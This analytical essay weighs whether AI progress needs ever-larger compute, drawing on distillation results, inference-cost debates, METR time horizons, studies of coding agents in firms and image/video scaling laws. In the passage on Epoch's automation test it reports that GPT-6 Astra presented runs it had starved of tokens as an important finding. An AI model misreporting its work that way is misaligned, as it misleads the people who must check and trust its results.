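Newer results give more direct evidence about coding. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored the same on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index as Claude Fable 5, released the month before, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe similar results for OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, compared with its top model, Astra.

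| Coding test | Cheaper model | More expensive model | Difference in score | Relative cost of cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Fable 5 | none (77 each) | one-fifth* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | none | about one-fifth |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | within 0.5 points | about one-fifth |

*Cost per task on the same firm's general index, $0.55 against $2.75.

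Outside coding, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, the company's own test of everyday tasks, at about one-seventh the cost.

These results strongly support claim (a), but price is an imperfect guide to compute. A model may be cheap because it is small, because it writes shorter answers, or because the company accepts a lower margin. One reader of Roodman and Bye suggests that investors are subsidising part of the fall in prices, since AI companies have been able to run at a loss. A cheap model that matches an expensive one from the same company may well have been trained on that model's outputs.

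### How much do cheap models owe to expensive ones?

DeepSeek made the dependence easy to see when it distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives the results on competition mathematics (AIME), an easier set of mathematics problems (MATH) and GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
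| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7B model looks close to its teacher, R1, on MATH but is 24 points behind on AIME, so how well distillation appears to work depends heavily on how hard the test is. The distilled 32B model is much smaller than R1 and needs far less memory, but it uses almost the same compute per token because R1, a mixture-of-experts model, activates only some of its parameters for each token.

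Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of ability.

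Distillation can't explain all of the catching up. Developers also copy published methods, and a model usually needs its own large-scale RL to reason well across many kinds of task. But distillation can help a lot. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens of them, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1.

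The fact that cheap models catch up doesn't show that scale is unnecessary, because every measured lag comes from a period in which the leaders kept training new, expensive models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would probably close most of the gap. After that they would have nothing better to copy, and their progress would depend on their own research. The lag therefore shows how quickly a capability spreads once somebody has it, not how quickly small models would improve alone.

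Developers can also make their strongest models much harder for others to distil by keeping them for their own staff or selling them only to selected customers. They can still use those models to train their own cheaper ones.

### Do small models cope with long or unfamiliar work?

Small models are probably worse than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch notes that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. In programming, weaker factual knowledge is likely to matter most with rare libraries and old languages, where the model has to remember details it can't work out, unless it can look them up.

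The private benchmarks point the same way. The lag of open models is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, as you would expect if developers had trained on the public questions or very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, because big companies with closed models see more varied data and get more feedback from business customers. However, the private results could overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can make a model perform worse. The comparison also covers open models in general, many of which are large.

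The evidence on long tasks is similar, though there is very little of it. When METR tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025, its time horizon was 58 minutes, according to a commenter on the same analysis. That was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier. For tasks that Kimi K2 could complete 80% of the time, the time horizon was only 15 minutes. Kimi K2 is a very large model, so one that fits on a gaming card would probably have done worse.

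OpenAI's cheaper models also fall further behind outside the coding tests on which they match Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled its predecessor's score on a benchmark of scientific work done through a command line. It cost an average of $5.47 per task, against $23.80 for GPT-6 Astra, but Business Today reports that Astra still had the highest score, 68.1%. On a test of general computer use, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 2.1 points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost. These gaps are modest given the savings, so the weakness on unfamiliar work is real but doesn't seem severe for the best cheap models, as opposed to the smallest ones.

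### Ord's argument that inference will stay expensive

All of this assumes that a new capability gets cheap soon after it appears. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, which the developer has to pay for in every answer. Training is paid for only once, so if a company spends $100 million on it and the model completes a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to each task. If each task also needs an extra dollar of inference, the company has to spend another $1 billion.

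Ord also thinks RL training is a poor substitute for inference compute. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, summarised in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much, with 100 times the RL compute. Both lines are straight on a logarithmic compute axis, so at half the slope, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

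That figure is quite uncertain. The RL line rises by about 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. Epoch adds that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the graphs have few data points, and that RL methods have probably improved since. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL line, 100 times the RL compute would improve results about as much as 100 times the inference compute.

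Epoch's main reply is that the cost of any given capability falls over time. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring that to $500 after two years. Epoch concedes that the fall could slow down, since distillation probably can't produce a capable agent below a certain size.

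The two arguments mostly address different things, because Ord describes the best model at any moment and Epoch describes a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* finds both trends in the same data. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore serve last year's quality to more people over time, but the newest quality to fewer.

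Coding may be a partial exception. Gundlach and colleagues find that rising inference prices account for about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but on SWE-bench Verified the frontier improved only about 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. They suggest that RL improved coding without directly making inference more expensive, contrary to what Ord expects. However, the coding result depends on very few models and may not hold for tasks longer than those in SWE-bench. In another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that the dollar cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

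### The cost of a person doing the same work

Epoch AI notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in response to Ord, argues for comparing the cost of an AI capability, even a new one, with the cost of paying a human to do the task. By that measure, an expensive answer can still be good value.

The comparison has to include failed attempts and the time it takes someone to check the work. If a model's attempts succeed independently, the expected cost of a finished task is

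cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a programmer would charge $800 for a task that takes a day. An expensive model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $50 of the programmer's time. A finished task then costs $140 on average instead of $800. Even at $300 per attempt, the model would still save money, because a finished task would cost $700.

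A model that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds just as often lowers the cost of a finished task to $108. That is only 23% less, even though the model is 80% cheaper, because most of the money is spent on checking. If the cheap model succeeds only a quarter of the time, a finished task costs $216, and the expensive model is the better buy. These prices are invented, but in general, as attempts get cheaper, reliability matters more than the price of the model. In the comments on Roodman and Bye, a reader named Mira expects the cost of completed, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

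## How much further can coding ability improve, and what limits its use now?

A coding model that masters one kind of job still has harder ones ahead of it, because programs can always be larger, take longer to build or start from a vaguer request. Small pieces of code do have a limit, since a function that already sorts a list correctly can't become more correct. Still pictures have a similar limit, because more realism is of little use to people once they can't tell a generated picture from a real photograph.

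An Anthropic engineer recently asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days, the model directed more than 1,000 other AI agents and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A prototype that boots is still far from an operating system that millions of people could rely on. Fable 5.2 also has some room to improve on existing tests. It scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

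### Measuring models by the length of the job

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known attempt to put jobs of very different sizes on one scale. It comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

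chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If H were 27 hours and k were 1, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 90% of tasks that take 3 hours. The horizon is a length of human work, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for 27 hours.

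In METR's latest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If the recent rate continued, horizons would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in another 22 months. The results so far show no sign that models are nearing a ceiling, though developers' computing power was also growing quickly throughout.

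### Why the exact horizon is uncertain

METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough to test the best models. Its January test suite, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said models had almost saturated it. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reported that the plausible range of this estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

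Longer tasks would narrow that range, but people have to attempt them first. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 32-hour tasks will soon be too easy as well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis used the average time of the people who succeeded and treated it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would put the latest result anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

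The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every task's human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

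In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the more basic objection that the tasks are too unlike real work for the graph to be worth much. A program must be able to score every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. They don't involve working with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes severely. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. METR itself listed the differences between its tasks and real ones, and has since tried to include more open-ended work.

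Models do less well on tasks that are hard to score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks, though performance there still lags.

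This difference would make sense if much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which needs an automatic grader. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024. It notes that the measures showing this speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Tasks from a real workplace

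Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. It grades the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November 2026 met that standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

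In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

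An AI that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean it can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would reject or send back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find the mistakes, and an error like the token limit is easy to miss because the report reads well.

The test is also harder than it looks. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and has now partly automated that task. If testers drop each task that a model masters, models can keep failing all the remaining tasks even as they become able to do a larger share of the work. Much of the test isn't programming, so it is better evidence about office work in general than about code.

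### Naam's critique of the graphs

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks badly overstate how long a job AI can handle, based on data from inside AI companies. Google and OpenAI have published their agents' success rates on real internal tasks of different lengths. By Naam's reading, the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

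Naam uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict METR-style horizons. The predicted horizons are 41 times as long as the real one for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. For OpenAI, the prediction is that a model will succeed four times out of five on a job of nearly nine hours, but staff get that reliability only on a job of about a quarter of an hour. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's graph would predict.

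Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR times people who are generally skilled but may not know the particular subject, and, as Naam acknowledges, a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, the OpenAI gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold.

The claim about growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March and October success rates for tasks of two lengths. The table below adds rough horizons, calculated with the earlier logistic formula and the middle of each task-length range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

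| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months. That means it doubled roughly every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, it grew only about 1.3-fold. These figures are extrapolated from two numbers a month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The last one matches Naam's partly by luck, since this calculation doesn't adjust for bad tasks. Still, Naam seems to be right that high reliability is improving slowly, though it would be wrong to conclude that real-world ability as a whole is improving slowly.

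An 80% threshold is also hard to use with messy data. If one request in five were too unclear for anyone to complete as written, even a perfect model would never succeed more than 80% of the time, whatever the length of the task. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its result depends on the share of such requests, which outsiders can only estimate.

According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also says that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If people now hand over harder work of the same length, the success rate will understate the improvement. Some large projects have also gone much better than the time horizons would suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or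 months. The same post, from early 2026, predicted that by the end of the year agents would probably succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks, and METR's 27-hour result supports that prediction.

Those projects had unusually precise goals. A C compiler has to turn valid C programs into working ones, and there are plenty of C programs to test it on. Most requests at work are much vaguer. The benchmark and the company data are both informative, but they cover different kinds of work, and the company data is closer to what programmers ordinarily do.

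Success also varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. So models could still improve a lot at programming itself, as well as at judgement.

### Is code review the new bottleneck?

A shortage of people to check code can look much like a weakness in the model, because both leave programmers spending their day reading AI-written code. If a model's code were always correct and always fit the project, nobody would need to look for bugs in it, so that work comes from the model's limited capability. People would still have to choose which product to build and decide whether to risk releasing it, and better code alone can't remove those limits.

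The largest field study found that companies get much more code from AI agents but not clearly more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compares changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. This works if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because adoption timing depended largely on how long each firm spent on security checks, legal approval and trials.

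Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. (A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main program.) Older AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as someone types, had much smaller effects. To measure finished work, the study counted the tasks and whole projects that firms marked as complete. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tasks didn't seem to get bigger, so a change in task size probably doesn't explain the small increases.

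Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could cancel the gain. Suppose a hypothetical team submits 100 pull requests a week and spends an hour reviewing each. If agents raise the number to 123 and the average review to 1.2 hours, the team needs about 148 hours of review a week. If it still has only 100 hours, it can review about 83 pull requests, fewer than before.

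More code of the same quality would leave reviewers behind, but it wouldn't explain why they send back a larger share for revision. Agents may write worse code, or reviewers may be stricter with code they know an AI wrote. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but its model of the process allows AI to change the quality of code as well as the quantity. At least part of the review bottleneck is probably due to the limits of the agents' coding ability.

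Benchmarks can hide this failure because code can pass every test and still be rejected. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people in charge of a software project, rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor quality or broken conventions. Some conventions are known only to the people who work on a project, so even a better model would need to be told about them or learn to ask.

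These results may already be out of date, because Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5. Firms may also need time to reorganise around agents. But the study covers hundreds of ordinary companies, so it is more useful for judging typical firms than anything the AI developers have published about themselves.

### What happens when agents check their own work

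One OpenAI team found it could ease the load on reviewers by giving its agents more work. Starting in August 2025, the team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months, its agents produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, as @IT's *5カ月でコード100万行を生成してソフトウェア構築 AIコーディングを生かすための工夫とは？* reports. That is roughly 2,300 lines a day for each engineer, far too many to read carefully.

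When human testing became the bottleneck, the team let the agents start the application, operate its interface and read its logs so that they could reproduce bugs and check their fixes. It also moved most code review to other agents. OpenAI estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The project shows that models with the right tools can take over some of the checking people do, but it doesn't prove that the code will be easy to maintain, because OpenAI sells these agents and the product was still in testing.

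Developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have also been finishing more large pieces of work. Epoch AI estimates that they merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Merged code has been added to the main program, so the project's checks didn't block it. But these developers use the agent to improve the agent itself, and few teams know its strengths and weaknesses as well. Epoch calls the data a sign of AI uplift, which seems about as strong a claim as the data support, since the team or its working habits may also have changed for other reasons.

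A small trial by METR supports the view that model ability still limits progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a trial in which participants each spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a few months of model progress. Everyone had the same goal and could measure success by timing the script, so nobody needed to debate what to build or wait for a colleague's approval. The trial was a pilot on one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note.

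Scientific software falls somewhere in between. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite old programs. One team rebuilt a program that matches genetic fragments to places in a genome. It tested the new version by running both on the same 10,000 fragments, and they agreed more than 99.8% of the time. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools and cut a run from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. But the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their results made scientific sense, and researchers building something new have no old program to check those results against.

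### People still choose most of what gets built

Even at OpenAI, where agents do much of the coding, people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, the company wrote in September. iXBT reports that staff told the company most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from people. In pretraining, however, some researchers developed ideas with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another claimed to be better than the models at spotting promising ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

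The time people need to decide what to build therefore limits the use of coding models today, though models may take over some of that work. Even perfect models can't help a company that has no use for more software, but there is little sign yet of such a lack of demand. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of expert work rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users run at least three agents at once at some point in a week. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment after firms adopted agents, though a firm might keep its engineers for reasons other than demand for more software.

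The cost of computing power also limits heavy use of agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at public prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Over a year of 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 per person. The company's real cost is probably lower, because public prices normally include a profit margin. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, alternatively, 40% of its staff.

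OpenAI has warned that its supply of compute, as well as its agents' ability, may increasingly determine how fast it can run experiments, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This matters for claim (c), since agents and experiments would have to share a fixed stock of chips. Most companies couldn't spend $2,400 a day on each programmer, so many that wanted to use agents as heavily as OpenAI does would run out of money for inference while they still had things to build.

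## How does image and video quality change with training compute?

Researchers can't test whether a picture looks right the way programmers can check code by running it, so research on scale in image and video models relies mostly on the loss, the model's average error when recovering a picture from noise. The loss falls steadily as training compute grows, much as it does in language models. It is less certain how much of that improvement people can see, and larger models still make basic mistakes about physics. There is also much less evidence than for code, and it comes from far smaller training runs than the leading developers use.

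### How a diffusion transformer works

Image and video generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, because even a 1,000 by 1,000 photo has a million pixels, far too many for a transformer to handle one by one. A separate network, the autoencoder, turns each small block of pixels into a short list of numbers and can later turn those numbers back into pixels. For video, it also combines neighbouring frames, which are mostly alike. Ethan He, an engineer who worked on video models at Nvidia and xAI, says in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* that people have also tried ordinary MP4 compression, but that it is extremely hard for transformers to learn from.

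The system then cuts the latent into small squares, usually 2 by 2, and each square becomes a token. In each layer of the transformer, an attention step first lets every token take in information from all the others. This helps a shadow match a lamp on the far side of the picture, or a face stay the same throughout a clip. The layer then processes each token separately. The user's text enters as extra tokens or through a similar attention step.

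To train the network, a program mixes a real image's latent with random noise:

noisy latent = t × clean latent + (1 − t) × noise

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the noisy latent, the text and t, and predicts the clean latent minus the noise, which is the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction. (Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, a slightly different way to pose the same problem.)

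To make an image, the system starts from pure noise (t = 0) and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a finished latent (t = 1). With 50 steps, each step raises t by 0.02.

### Why a short clip costs as much as 160 images

A 720p image has 1,280 by 720 pixels. An autoencoder that shrinks height and width 8-fold reduces it to 160 by 90, and grouping the result into 2-by-2 squares, each of which becomes one token, gives 80 by 45, or 3,600 tokens. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has about 120 frames. Common video autoencoders keep the first frame separate and combine the rest in groups of four, so 121 frames become 31, and the clip has 31 × 3,600 = 111,600 tokens.

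The clip has 31 times as many tokens as the image, and each token also costs more to process, because attention compares it with all the others. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, give the cost as

training FLOP per token = ¾ × N × (7 + n/d)

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of tokens in the image or clip, and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. The formula follows from counting the operations. In each layer, the work on a single token takes about 28d² FLOP, and comparing it with n tokens takes another 4nd. A layer has 16d² parameters, and training takes about three times as many FLOP as running the network once.

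For a model with a width of 3,072, the comparison looks like this:

| | 720p image | Five-second 720p clip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (n) | 3,600 | 111,600 |
| n/d | 1.2 | 36.3 |
| 7 + n/d | 8.2 | 43.3 |
| Relative cost of training on it once | 1 | about 164 |

Attention accounts for about 14% of the compute for the image and 84% for the clip. Doubling the clip's length from five seconds to ten multiplies the compute by about 3.6. The same ratios apply to each denoising step when the finished model generates an image or clip.

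Developers can avoid some of this by using kinds of attention that need less compute. *Chimera*, an Adobe study by Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), replaces ordinary attention in three-quarters of the layers with an operation whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the clip. If that removed three-quarters of the attention compute and the new operation added none, one clip would take about 70 times as much compute as one image instead of 164 times. In a test with 255,000 tokens, the new design ran 2.14 times as fast as a version with ordinary attention in those layers.

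### The scaling laws for images and video

Scaling laws for diffusion transformers have the same form as those for language models. Yin and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, fitted an early one for video, using four models with 17 to 260 million parameters and clips of 17 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. The law then predicted the loss of a model with 1.07 billion parameters to within 0.03%. However, they started from the weights of an existing image model, so they were partly measuring how well a model adds motion to things it can already depict.

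Ge and colleagues trained their models from scratch. They did 36 usable runs on images of 256 by 256 pixels, with up to 2.2e21 FLOP, and 30 runs on 180p video, with up to 9.5e20 FLOP. These are the laws they fitted, with D as the number of image or video tokens:

image loss = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

video loss = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

The first number in each is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since a noisy picture never reveals exactly what lies underneath. The rest is avoidable. If a developer splits its compute between model size and data in the best way, the image law gives these losses:

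| Training compute | Image loss | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 0.145 | 0.019 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 0.139 | 0.013 |
| 1e22 FLOP (extrapolated) | 0.135 | 0.009 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 31% of the remaining avoidable loss for images and 34% for video. The fits show no sign of a sudden ceiling, but each tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before and removes less loss.

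#### Bigger models or more data?

The laws also indicate how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and number of tokens, which Ge and colleagues estimated in three ways. The first takes the best result across all runs at each level of compute, the second compares models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets, and the third uses the fitted equations. Each exponent below shows how fast the best model size or number of tokens grows with training compute.

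| Method | Images: model size | Images: tokens | Video: model size | Video: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result at each budget | 0.505 | 0.484 | 0.564 | 0.431 |
| Comparison at fixed budgets | 0.481 | 0.511 | 0.555 | 0.444 |
| Fitted equations | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

The first method implies that a developer with ten times the compute should make an image model about 3.2 times as big and train it on 3.0 times as many tokens. For a video model, the figures are 3.7 and 2.7. Ge and colleagues suggest that video models need to be larger because they have to learn how objects and cameras move as well as how things look.

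That difference is plausible but not well established. The three methods all use the same runs, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. When Ge and colleagues refitted the equations on random subsets of the runs, the 80% interval for the video model-size exponent was 0.47 to 0.80, which includes the values for images. Yin and colleagues had found an exponent of only 0.41 for video, which would favour adding data over enlarging the model. Their pretrained starting point, smaller budgets and different design could all have contributed to the lower exponent.

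Tuning affects the estimate of how fast the best model size grows with compute about as much as the difference between images and video does. A badly chosen learning rate raises a model's loss by an amount that depends on the model's size. Yin and colleagues' scaling exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.52 when they used fixed settings instead of tuned ones, and poor tuning raised the exponent in Adobe's image experiments from 0.505 to 0.588. A developer who relied on the badly tuned results would build models that were too big and train them too briefly.

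Image models seem to need a lot of data for their size. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the video company Luma AI, tested models of up to 2 billion parameters with compute budgets from about 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP. It found that the best ratio is about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual rule for language models. At that ratio, a model with 2 billion parameters would need 400 billion image tokens, or about 390 million images of 512 by 512 pixels.

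Doubling that ratio of tokens to parameters while keeping training compute fixed raises the loss by less than 0.5%. The resulting model is about 29% smaller, so it needs correspondingly less compute to generate each image. The same change raises the loss more in language models. Training an image model on too little data, however, seriously harms its performance.

#### How far the laws reach

The scaling laws have held up when researchers extended them, though only a short way beyond the models used to fit them. At Valeo's AI lab, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 video models on driving footage for *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*. They predicted the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times as large as any in the fit, to within 3.6%. They also write that scale is "almost entirely" responsible for generated video that looks real. Their scaling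 laws can't test this claim, because the laws only predict loss on driving footage.

Commercial models are much larger than most of the models in these experiments. Yin and colleagues note that Meta trained Movie Gen, a video model with 30 billion parameters, on 6,144 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, those chips could perform 1e22 FLOP, the top of Luma's range, in about an hour and a half. Using the published scaling laws to predict what the next commercial model will gain from a larger run therefore means extrapolating a long way.

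Better methods can replace some of the compute. Ge and colleagues trained their own design, Chimera, and a copy of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 on the same data. Chimera reached a loss of 0.149 with 6.27e19 FLOP, 6.8 times less than the 4.29e20 FLOP Wan needed (their abstract gives 7.3 times). By the image law above, a 6.8-fold gain in compute efficiency removes about 27% of the avoidable loss, nearly as much as a training run ten times as large. This supports claim (b), that developers can reach new quality without larger training runs. But a factor of about 2.4 came from a better way of setting learning rates and similar values, which might have improved Wan too.

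Methods from language models don't always carry over to image and video models. Mixture of experts gave only about a 1.5-fold gain in the Adobe experiments, and Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, did worse than the standard one. Developers of image and video models therefore need to run their own experiments to make training cheaper, rather than rely on language-model research alone.

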